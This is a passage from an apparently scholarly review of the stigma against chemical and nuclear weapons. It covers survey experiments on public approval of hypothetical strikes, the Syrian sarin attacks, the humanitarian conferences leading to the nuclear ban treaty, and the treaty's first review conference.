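Nuclear weapons can kill far more people than gas, but the stigma against using them is not always stronger. *The lesser evil* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023) surveyed 2,350 Americans and Britons about a hypothetical war in which an American and British coalition had invaded North Korea and was losing many soldiers. Each person judged one randomly assigned kind of strike. Forty-three percent approved of conventional bombing, 21 percent of a nuclear strike and 14 percent of a chemical one, even though people expected more civilian deaths from nuclear strikes than from chemical ones. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers found a similar preference for a low-yield nuclear weapon over gas in an attack on a terrorist camp.

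Smetana and colleagues considered whether recent footage of gas victims in Syria might have made chemical weapons seem worse than nuclear ones, whose victims most people know only from old black-and-white photographs. They did not test this directly. In a follow-up survey, most respondents called the two weapons equally immoral. But 60 percent associated nuclear weapons more with modern, powerful countries, and only 6 percent said that of chemical weapons. People tended to link chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states". These associations fit Price's argument about civilisation better than an explanation based on suffering.

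Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found the opposite order. They asked 1,046 Americans to rate strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory, randomly varying the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths. People disliked nuclear strikes most, then biological and chemical ones, though the gap between nuclear and chemical weapons was small. Some of the difference between the studies may be because the adversaries in this one had nuclear weapons, whereas in the Korean scenario the coalition had already destroyed the enemy's.

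Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most, and 71 percent of their respondents said the number of deaths was very important. Yet replacing a conventional weapon with a chemical one lowered approval of a strike by 0.73 points on a five-point scale, while raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered it by only 0.57. Respondents also cared about the kind of weapon, regardless of how many people it killed.

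Some of this disapproval is insincere. In *Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) used a method that lets people reveal a view without stating it openly. They found that 10 to 17 percent of Americans misreport their opinion of chemical weapons when asked directly. These people can still help sustain a norm, since they evidently expect others to think badly of them for breaking it.

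### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs held by rebels fighting President Bashar al-Assad. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. Within hours, residents had posted videos of children convulsing and rows of bodies without wounds, so the images became public without a government having to fly in journalists.

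Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that more than 100,000 casualties in Syria had not moved other governments to act, but the gas did. President Barack Obama, who had called chemical weapons a red line the year before, threatened air strikes and said that "the world set a red line". The footage won him little support for the strikes. The British parliament voted against taking part, and more Americans opposed the strikes than favoured them in polls. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention that autumn, and by the following summer other countries had shipped out about 1,300 tons of chemicals it had declared.

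That October, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, and most governments condemned it. But the attacks resumed in 2014, mainly with chlorine, which is hard to ban outright because it has legal industrial uses. In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. International inspectors had never accepted that Syria's list of its stocks was complete.

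President Donald Trump said the pictures of dead children from Khan Shaykhun had affected him deeply. Two days after the attack, he ordered a strike of 59 missiles on a Syrian air base. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate of the UN-backed investigators who had blamed Syria. A year after Khan Shaykhun, gas killed dozens of people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in response.

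Assad's government always denied using gas, so it evidently thought that admitting it would hurt the government. It was less afraid of being punished for using gas. Assad surrendered the most weapons in 2013, when he faced worldwide outrage and a threat of air strikes, and when Russia, his main ally, had reason to press him to accept a deal. Videos of later gas attacks were just as terrible, but they led to at most a brief round of missile strikes, and he stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

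## The humanitarian conferences and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

The ban on chemical weapons became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all of them, agreed to give them up. The countries with nuclear weapons have not agreed to do the same. In 2017, 122 other governments adopted a ban on nuclear weapons after seven years of diplomacy known as the humanitarian initiative. Most nuclear-armed governments stayed away from it, but survivors had a prominent place. The initiative's speeches, programmes and treaty text are public, so the survivors' influence on governments is much easier to trace here than in the secret minutes of the 1950s.

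### A different question

For decades, diplomats had mostly argued about whether deterrence works. Governments with nuclear weapons have an advantage in that argument because they employ the strategists and hold the intelligence, and nobody can test what would have happened without the bomb. From about 2010, governments without nuclear weapons began asking what a nuclear explosion does to people and who could help them. Doctors, relief workers and survivors could answer those questions, and the answers mattered to every country because the effects would cross borders. In *Paving the way for an international ban on nuclear weapons*, the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed this as a move from talking about deterrence to talking about an "unacceptable humanitarian threat".

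The UN disarmament office's *Treaty overview* traces the renewed interest to the 2010 conference that reviewed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All the treaty's members, including the five nuclear powers it recognises, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Governments that wanted a ban quoted that phrase for years afterwards.

They argued, roughly, that nobody could care for the victims of a nuclear explosion in a city, so the only remedy is to prevent one. They added that as long as the weapons exist, somebody may use them on purpose or by mistake, and concluded that governments should get rid of them.

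The last step is the weakest, because the size of the harm is a good reason to make nuclear war less likely but does not show that abolition would do so. Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons kept the peace between the countries that had them. If he was right, abolishing them might lead to more major wars, and countries might race to rebuild the bomb during one. Changing the question only postponed this dispute.

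### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway hosted the first conference in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013, and 127 states attended. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council boycotted it, saying it would "divert discussion and focus" from other forums, according to *Conference report* by the campaigners Fihn and Acheson. India and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed countries that came.

UN agencies told the delegates in Oslo that they could not respond effectively to a nuclear attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that nobody had the capacity to do so or could develop it. Other speakers drew on simulations, records from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and evidence from the reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded in *Chair’s summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2013)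 that it was "unlikely" that any state or international body could cope adequately.

Akira Kawasaki (2013), co-chair of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, was more definite. In *Nuclear preparedness?*, he told the conference that no meaningful relief was possible, citing the experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Relief agencies know what they can and can't do, so their judgement deserves some trust, although the Red Cross was also calling for abolition.

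Eide's summary refers to experts and "historical experience" but not to survivors. Survivors were much more prominent in Nayarit, Mexico, where 146 states met in February 2014. The programme of the *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) gave the hibakusha, who had lived through the atomic bombings, an hour and three quarters in the first session after the opening ceremony, before most of the experts spoke.

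One of those experts was Masao Tomonaga, who ran a Red Cross hospital in Nagasaki. *Conference on humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons opens in Mexico* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2014) reports his estimate that a one-megaton bomb, more than sixty times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, would quickly kill 370,000 people in a city of a million. *Mexico conference marks turning point towards nuclear weapon ban*, a campaign release reposted by Simeon (2014), also names the physician Ira Helfand and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Both have warned that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and cause famine far from the fighting.

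The Mexican chair stated the Norwegian conclusion more strongly. The chair's summary of the *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) described it as "a fact" that nobody could provide the help needed after a nuclear explosion. The chair also called for a legally binding agreement, arguing that in the past countries had eliminated weapons after outlawing them. Chemical weapons fit that pattern only partly, because the superpowers agreed to cut their stocks before the ban.

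The third conference, in Vienna that December, drew 158 states. It was the first the United States attended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons Conference in Vienna*. Victims of nuclear tests testified alongside the hibakusha. The official report, Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), mentions the value of testimony for educating young people. It repeats that nobody could cope with a nuclear explosion in a populated area but acknowledges that preparation might help a little, for instance after a terrorist attack with a crude device.

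The Vienna conference also paid more attention to risk. Survivors could describe what one bomb had done in 1945, but they had no special knowledge of how likely another explosion was. Austria's report therefore relies on other evidence, including evidence about human error, cyber-attacks on command systems, and weapons kept ready to launch at short notice. Chatham House had published its study of 13 near misses the same year. Austria's report concludes that even a low probability of a nuclear catastrophe is unacceptable, and that such a catastrophe would damage the climate and food supplies well beyond the countries at war.

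The American intervention at the Vienna conference was poorly received. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear States Face Barrage of Criticism in Vienna* (2014) reports that Richard Lennane, who ran a small disarmament group, got a laugh by saying that the American delegate had used up the goodwill from attending with one "diplomatically inept" intervention. Britain's representative, Susan le Jeune d'Allegeershecque, was more conciliatory in *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference* (2014), agreeing that using nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences. But Britain kept its weapons. A government can accept every fact about the victims and still believe that threatening such harm prevents it.

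That remains the usual position of the nuclear powers. In 2024 more than 130 countries voted at the UN for a new scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. France and Britain voted against it and the United States abstained. Shizuka Kuramitsu, a policy researcher from Hiroshima, reports in a newsletter of the Hiroshima Peace Culture Foundation (2026) that they said the consequences were already well known. If officials do understand the consequences, more testimony about burns and radiation sickness is unlikely to change their policy, though those who say they know may never have fully grasped them.

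### From a pledge to a treaty

The Vienna conference ended without an agreed plan. Tanaka (2014), in *Vienna conference closes*, reported that the chair's summary covered both an outright ban and the step-by-step disarmament that the nuclear powers preferred. So Austria issued its own pledge to work with others to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. The pledge became the Humanitarian Pledge in May 2015 as more countries endorsed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014*.

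In 2016 the UN General Assembly called a conference to negotiate a ban. Delegates met in New York for one week in March 2017 and about three weeks in June and July. Japan sent a delegation to the opening, denounced the effort and left. On 7 July the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, cast the only vote against. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth country ratified it.

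Members of the treaty may not develop, test, make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. The ban goes well beyond the nuclear taboo, which covers only first use.

The treaty's preamble mentions the hibakusha twice, once for their "unacceptable suffering" and once for their work towards abolition. It also recognises people harmed by nuclear tests and includes the Oslo finding that nobody can adequately deal with the consequences of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly survey of countries' compliance, prints the full text.

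Under Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty, each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people in its jurisdiction harmed by nuclear weapons, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other members should help if they can. A country that has used or tested nuclear weapons is also responsible for assisting the members it harmed, but only if it joins the treaty. Since none of the nuclear-armed states has joined, the duty falls mostly on the countries where the victims live.

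Kuramitsu says that hibakusha from Japan and elsewhere played a central role in this diplomacy. The conference programmes and the treaty text support this as far as the agenda and wording are concerned. It is less clear whether there would have been a treaty without the hibakusha. The relief agencies had reached their main conclusion at Oslo, before survivors had the opening session, and many governments had their own reasons to be impatient. The UN's permanent disarmament forum in Geneva had been deadlocked for more than 15 years, and the nuclear powers were modernising weapons they had promised to negotiate away.

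### Membership and the first review

The treaty had 75 full members when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying, according to a UN News report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together, these 101 countries make up just over half of the world's states.

No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and neither has any of the 33 "umbrella states", the allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection. Most of these allies are in Europe, where 33 of 47 countries oppose the treaty, while all 54 African countries support it, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). Support is also strong in the Pacific, although the Marshall Islands, whose people suffered some of the worst injuries from testing, is still undecided.

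At the five-day review conference in New York, Setsuko Thurlow spoke on the opening day for the communities that nuclear weapons have harmed. She was 13 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, and she remembered her sister Ayako and Ayako's four-year-old child begging for water until they died. *Survivors, Experts Call for Inclusive, Community-Centered Nuclear Justice at UN Forum* (Karim, 2026) describes a separate event where families of survivors also spoke.

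On 4 December the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a voluntary system for helping victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In 2023 they had hoped to establish the fund at their next meeting, but in 2025 they asked for a report by July 2026 instead. Survivors have not yet got the fund, although they evidently had enough influence to get a duty of assistance into the treaty.

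Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration also condemned the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The humanitarian initiative had made progress partly by setting aside the debate over deterrence. Its supporters have since returned to that debate, beginning with a formal consultation on security concerns in 2023. They probably had little choice, because the countries they still need to persuade believe in deterrence.

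### Stigma without the nuclear powers

Supporters of the treaty know that it binds no country that has nuclear weapons, but they think a ban can still make the weapons disreputable. Each new member is another government calling the weapons illegitimate. That gives campaigners in countries allied with nuclear powers a specific demand to make, and it makes it more awkward for those countries' leaders to defend nuclear weapons. Tim Wright of ICAN, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, writes in the Hiroshima Peace Culture Foundation newsletter that each signature "strengthens the global norm" and creates pressure for abolition.

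The history of poison gas gives this theory some support, because the 1899 ban on gas shells gained more authority than its drafters had expected. But the major powers helped write the early rules on gas, whereas most nuclear-armed states have opposed the TPNW from the start.

Critics reply that the treaty has not removed a single warhead and has no effective way to verify that a country has disarmed. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, they also think it is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There is little evidence for the last claim. In May 2026 a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time running, according to Lennon's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) and UN News. But the first of those failures came in 2015, two years before the TPNW existed.

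The critics have a stronger argument when they point to the behaviour of nuclear-armed states. Russia has repeatedly made nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising or expanding their arsenals. This doesn't prove that the treaty had no effect, because things might have been worse without it. But supporters can't credit the treaty with the continued absence of nuclear war either, since nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 72 years before the vote.

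Russia's threats were also an early test of whether the members would enforce the stigma. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, they removed language aimed at Russia from a draft declaration, although the draft did not name the country. The meeting's president, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, said they did so to balance the opinions of the participating countries, the Hiroshima Peace Media Center reported. The final text condemned all nuclear threats, whoever made them. That principle is defensible, but a norm works partly by embarrassing the people who break it, and governments are more reluctant to criticise a powerful partner than to condemn a weapon.

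So far, supporters can point to more signatures and stronger declarations, but to no clear case of a nuclear-armed government changing its forces or plans because of the treaty.

### Opinion in Japan and the United States

The supporters' theory depends heavily on public opinion in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on them. Three political scientists ran a survey experiment in Japan and another in the United States to test whether people would still support the treaty after hearing their governments' criticism of it.

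Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) surveyed 1,333 people in Japan in August 2019 for *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*. Everyone read a short description of the treaty. Immediately afterwards, a randomly chosen group of 260 said whether Japan should join. In that group, 75 percent said yes, 17.7 percent said no and the rest were undecided. Support was at least 65 percent in every age group, region, income bracket and political party.

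The other respondents each read one argument against the treaty before answering. Some read that it might weaken the American nuclear umbrella, and others that it had no proper means of verification or that it might damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another group read a false claim, which the researchers later corrected, that 74 percent of people like them opposed the treaty. Support was between 72 and 75 percent in all the groups, with no statistically significant differences.

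Americans were easier to persuade. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, ran a similar experiment with 1,219 people. Arguments about security and verification worked best, each cutting support for the treaty by nearly 20 percentage points. But the criticism had little effect on people's existing opposition to nuclear weapons. Many Americans apparently dislike these weapons but can lose confidence in the treaty as a way to eliminate them.

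The experiments varied the arguments people read, not how much survivor testimony they had heard, so they cannot show whether testimony made Japanese opinion firm. Baron and colleagues think Japan's history explains the firmness, and they describe attention to the hibakusha as a "critical element" in the movement's success. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways. Most obviously, Japanese people may identify with the victims because they come from the same country. The timing may also have mattered, since the survey began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki. A poll that year by the broadcaster NHK found somewhat lower support, at 65.9 percent. With only about 260 people in each group, the Japanese experiment could easily have missed a shift of five points, though not one as large as the American shift.

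Baron and colleagues predicted that Japanese leaders would not be able to "hide from" the treaty. Six years later, Japan still hasn't joined. Its government relies on American nuclear protection, and Washington pressed it to stay out. In a December 2026 newsletter piece, *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, Kawasaki (2026) describes a debate in Japan about relaxing the country's long-standing refusal to allow nuclear weapons into its territory, in case the United States wants to deploy a new cruise missile in East Asia. Japan has probably heard more from survivors than any other country, and most of its people want the treaty, but its leaders have so far decided that they need American nuclear weapons more.

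## Survey experiments on public support for nuclear strikes

People can want to abolish nuclear weapons and still approve of using them in a war. In the American survey by Herzog and colleagues, 65 percent wanted to eliminate the weapons through the ban treaty. In another survey, almost 60 percent of Americans would have approved of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) points out how odd these results look together. Support for a treaty is evidently a poor guide to what people would accept in wartime, so political scientists have tried to measure that directly by asking people to imagine a war.

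Some scholars call these survey experiments the second wave of research on the nuclear taboo, after a first wave of studies of leaders and their records. The Nuclear Taboo Database lists about ninety academic articles from the past decade, and more than 40 percent of them relied mainly on surveys. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on the reasons for the non-use of nuclear weapons, the second wave has brought new methods more than new theories. Many of the experiments still compare fear of retaliation with moral belief as reasons for restraint, much as Waltz and Tannenwald would have understood them.

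### An invented war with Iran

American approval of the Hiroshima bombing has fallen since 1945, which some scholars see as a sign of a taboo. But a question about Hiroshima doesn't make respondents choose between a nuclear strike and an invasion, the choice the American government believed it faced. Sagan and Valentino (2017) wrote a modern version of that choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*.

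Participants read that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier in the Persian Gulf and killed more than 2,400 people, about as many as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invaded and lost 10,000 troops in several months of fighting. The president could either send the army on to Tehran, with another 20,000 American deaths expected, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear weapon on Mashhad, its second-largest city.

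Each participant read a randomly assigned version of the scenario. In one, the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians. In another, it would kill two million, and in a third, the Air Force would kill 100,000 with conventional bombs. Everyone then said which option they preferred and whether they would approve if the president ordered the strike. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference between their answers must come from the version they read.

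More than half of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 people to the invasion. War on the Rocks reports that the only air strike they liked less than the invasion was the nuclear strike that killed two million. But the higher death toll hardly affected approval of the president's decision, which was close to 60 percent for both nuclear strikes. Support for the conventional bombing was only modestly higher, so the use of a nuclear weapon put off few people. Researchers returned to the scenario in 2026 to study psychic numbing, the failure of feeling to keep up with the number of victims.

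Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that Americans' belief in sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". He and Valentino concluded that opinion had changed relatively little since 1945, which may be too pessimistic. Approval of the real bombings in 1945 was about 25 points higher than approval of the hypothetical one in their survey. The questions are too different for the gap to prove much, since people in 1945 were judging an attack that seemed to have already won the war, but the gap hardly suggests that opinion stayed the same.

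The scenario also gives people a strong reason to want revenge, because Iran attacks first and kills thousands. Truman's government was in a fairly similar position in 1945, but the attack makes the result a worse guide to wars that the United States starts.

### When the nuclear weapon works better

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) started the second wave of experiments with *Atomic Aversion*. They gave Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. They kept the expected civilian deaths the same for both options and varied the chance that each strike would succeed.

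When a nuclear and a conventional strike were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one, about half preferred the nuclear strike. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, far from a belief that using them is unthinkable. People who consider nuclear strikes taboo should reject them even when they are more likely to work.

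These survey results are strong evidence against a taboo in Tannenwald's sense among the American public, though most people did avoid the nuclear weapon when it offered no advantage. They are weaker evidence against her account of why leaders did not use nuclear weapons, because that account never depended on every voter sharing the taboo.

Those who opposed the nuclear strike seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. T. V. Paul explains governments' restraint the same way, and his word "tradition" fits these respondents better than "taboo" does.

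### Describing the victims

Participants learned that 100,000 civilians would die, but neither scenario described what a nuclear explosion does to people. If testimony and photographs build restraint, telling people about the injuries should make them less willing to support a strike. Two political scientists tested this in 2018.

For *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, Koch and Wells (2019) ran a survey with the polling firm YouGov. Participants read an article about a hostile country that was trying to develop nuclear weapons and might someday threaten the United States. They had to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on the country's weapons facility. One group read nothing about the aftermath, a second read what each strike would do to the city's buildings and surroundings, and a third read what each would do to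 its civilians.

| | No information about the aftermath | Read about harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the nuclear strike | 22% | 14% |
| Would approve if the president ordered it | 67% | 35% |

The drop in approval is among the largest effects in this literature and four times the drop in preference. Preference had little room to fall because most people already preferred the conventional strike. The description mainly affected people who would have gone along with the president. If everyone who preferred the nuclear strike also approved of it, about 45 percent of the uninformed group would have accepted a nuclear strike they had not chosen, compared with about 21 percent of those who read about the victims.

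Some participants were mistaken about how people die in a nuclear attack. One chose the nuclear option to spare people suffering, thinking that victims of a cruise missile would "linger on". General Groves had encouraged the same idea in his 1945 Senate testimony. Vivid information can therefore work partly by correcting a factual error, which is a smaller change than altering someone's morals.

Participants who read about the injuries also had more sympathy for the civilians and were less likely to blame them for their government's actions, according to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022). But some of them may have been thinking about such a strike on their own country. In a second experiment, Koch and Wells found that an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also lowered support. Sympathy and fear for oneself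 pushed people in the same direction, as they had in the campaign against fallout, and the design does not cleanly separate their effects.

There are three reasons not to apply the result directly to survivors' testimony. The first is that participants learned about both nuclear and conventional weapons, whereas a survivor of Hiroshima describes only one. Reading about conventional injuries might have made the nuclear ones seem worse by comparison, or less unusual, so describing the nuclear strike alone could have a larger or smaller effect than the one Koch and Wells measured.

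They also mention no photographs or named victims. Written description appears to have been enough, which would be good news for anyone trying to convey a harm that nobody has photographed. But it described something that had really happened to people, and participants had every reason to believe it.

The third reason is that the scenario made restraint easy, because no American soldiers were about to die and a conventional strike was available. Participants in the Iran experiment had to accept 20,000 American deaths to spare Mashhad. Koch and Wells did not test whether a description of burns would matter to people facing that choice. They call the taboo, "if it exists", fragile, because large numbers of Americans were willing to use nuclear weapons unless they were told what the weapons would do.

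### Arguments that survive a reply

In a real crisis, people who heard about the victims would also hear officials argue that the strike was necessary. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, tried to reproduce this by giving people messages against using nuclear weapons, followed by strong counterarguments. They think a message reduces support only if it contains something people have not already taken into account, matters to them, and keeps its effect after they hear the reply.

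Counterarguments could undo the modest effects of most of their messages, including those about the law and the military value of nuclear weapons. The exception was a warning that using nuclear weapons might make America's adversaries more likely to use them later. In *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an article from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, Valentino said that this message "stuck" and kept reducing support despite counterarguments. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects than this warning.

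This fits the 2013 finding that opponents of nuclear use worry about precedent. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to build restraint on compassion, because the argument with a lasting effect appeals to Americans' own safety. Moral arguments may also have had little effect because people had heard them before. People already know that nuclear weapons kill civilians, but fewer have thought about the precedent an American strike would set for other governments.

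Still, an argument that killing civilians is wrong is different from a description of a burned child. Sagan and Valentino tested arguments together with replies to them, while Koch and Wells tested descriptions without a reply. A study combining the two would show whether the fall in support from 67 to 35 percent would hold if participants also heard a speech by the president about the soldiers he is trying to save.

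Reminders of existing rules can also lower support. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment for a 2020 article, but had some participants think about the ethical and legal norms against targeting civilians. Fewer of these participants supported the saturation bombing of a city. In an article that Iran Daily reprinted, Carpenter later cited the survey as a reason to expect Americans to care about people in Iranian cities in a full-scale war.

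She and Montgomery think such norms do restrain people, and they debated the point with Sagan and Valentino in the journal *International Security*. The two pairs' results are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests, because many people seem to hold the rule against killing civilians but do not think of it when a survey presents a military problem. A reminder brings it to mind, though a counterargument may undo the effect. If so, the norm would be most effective in a country where officials, lawyers and journalists kept mentioning it during the crisis.

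### Opinion in other countries

Americans are not unusually willing to use nuclear weapons. In a 2022 study, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino gave similar choices to people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to approve of nuclear strikes, the French were about as willing as the Americans, and the British were less willing. Neither the British nor the French treated nuclear use as unthinkable, although the taboo supposedly applies in their countries too.

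People are more cautious about nuclear strikes when the target also has nuclear weapons. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had made nuclear threats. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found low support in Japan, South Korea and the United States for nuclear strikes on North Korea. In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz reviews this work and points out that strikes on nuclear-armed countries are an easy test for a norm, because fear of retaliation would also produce low support.

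Schwartz also ran his own experiments, three in the United States and one in India, varying which country carried out the strike. They bear on how allies would react to a nuclear strike, the worry that held Eisenhower back. In 1950, the American policy paper NSC 68 predicted that people in Western Europe would be more likely than Americans to doubt that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union was just. Schwartz found no significant difference between people's approval of a nuclear strike by their own country and by an ally or partner. They approved less when an unfriendly country carried out the strike, but they also approved less of that country's conventional attacks.

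Schwartz concludes that leaders who fear losing their allies over a nuclear strike are probably mistaken. That may be true now, but Europeans in 1953 expected the Soviets to retaliate by bombing European cities, a risk that participants in his experiments did not face.

*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* has the widest data, from a June 2023 survey, without experimental groups, of 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents. It scored each person's support for deterrence from zero to three, with points for approving of American nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack on an ally, approving of it for a nuclear attack, and wanting their own country to build nuclear weapons or more of them. A second score, for disarmament, counted support for the ban treaty, support for cuts to the American arsenal, and a strong belief that using nuclear weapons can never be morally justified.

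In every country a majority scored at least one point on both the disarmament and deterrence scales, and the most common result was moderate support for both. This held for veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who worked on policy, so ignorance does not explain it. The researchers suggest that people may want disarmament eventually and deterrence until then, or disarmament for other countries and deterrence for their own.

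Many of these people hold views that are consistent with the taboo, however. Tannenwald's taboo forbids only first use. Somebody who supports the ban treaty and would also approve of answering a nuclear attack in kind counts as holding competing views, but could still believe in the taboo completely. Approving of nuclear strikes in response to conventional attacks does conflict with it.

Russians have had the most exposure to official talk of nuclear use. Before the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO over the Baltic states. They repeated the study after the invasion, by which time Russian politicians and commentators had been calling for nuclear strikes. Approval had not changed significantly, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the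 Russians Love Their Children Too*. Russians disapproved of nuclear use about as much in a war with Ukraine over Crimea as in the Baltic scenario.

Smetana and Onderco think the threats may have made nuclear use seem more normal while the war made people more afraid of NATO's reply, so the two effects cancelled out. Perhaps neither attitude changed much, or Russians answer pollsters carefully in wartime. In any case, years of nuclear threats did not visibly weaken the public's aversion to nuclear use, which was more durable than the American experiments would suggest.

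### From invented wars to a real one

The United States and Israel attacked Iran, the country in the scenario, on 28 February 2026. Americans were less supportive of the actual war than answers about the hypothetical one might suggest. *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (Loffman, 2026) reported that 56 percent opposed the military action in early March and 44 percent supported it. Support had fallen to one in three by late July, according to *Only 1 in 3 Americans supports war against Iran* (Xinhua, 2026), which cites a Reuters/Ipsos series in which support never reached 40 percent.

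This matters for the experiments because much of the support they found was willingness to back a president. Koch and Wells thought people might be rallying round their leader, as they often do in a national crisis. *War with No Rally* (2026), a University of Maryland study, found no such effect in the real war. In a March AP-NORC poll, *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone too far*, only 27 percent trusted President Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons. The president in a survey scenario usually has no name, party or record, and some people who approve of his strike would probably object to the same order from a president they disliked.

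The real war is an imperfect test of the experiments' findings, because the United States and Israel struck first and no American army was stalled outside Tehran. Sixty-two percent of AP-NORC's respondents opposed sending ground troops. That could mean that Americans are less warlike than the experiments suggest, or that they would be desperate to avoid further ground fighting once an invasion had begun. Sagan and Valentino found them willing to bomb a city in that second situation.

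The short duration of these experiments limits what they can show about survivors' influence more than their lack of realism does. Participants answer within minutes of reading a page or two, whereas the argument about the taboo concerns beliefs that formed over decades. The comparison group also already knows about Hiroshima. Its members have seen pictures of the mushroom cloud, and some have read Hersey or heard a survivor speak. Koch and Wells therefore measured the effect of reading a few more paragraphs on top of that earlier exposure. A small effect today would be compatible with a large effect in the past if earlier testimony had already persuaded most of the people it could. Researchers can't test this experimentally, because they would need a comparison country that had gone eighty years without survivor testimony.

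### Whether officials would listen

Critics of the second wave have asked why voters' opinions matter, since voters do not order nuclear strikes. Earlier studies had found that officials and the public often differ about such strikes and that officials can be very reluctant to order them. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, a June 2025 working paper summarised by National Affairs, Smetana and colleagues tested whether public opinion would change officials' advice.

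The participants were 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees who worked on policy and 406 British ones. Each played the national security adviser and read a classified memo about a crisis. In the first scenario, Iran ignored a public warning and attacked American or British bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. A nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, while a conventional strike had a moderate chance and would cause less collateral damage. The memo also included a poll. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81 percent opposed it.

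| | Likely to advise a nuclear strike: public opposed → public in favour | Thought their own leader likely to prefer one: public opposed → public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% → 57% | 48% → 67% |
| UK government employees | 26% → 42% | 37% → 59% |
| UK members of parliament | 19% → 35% | 23% → 36% |

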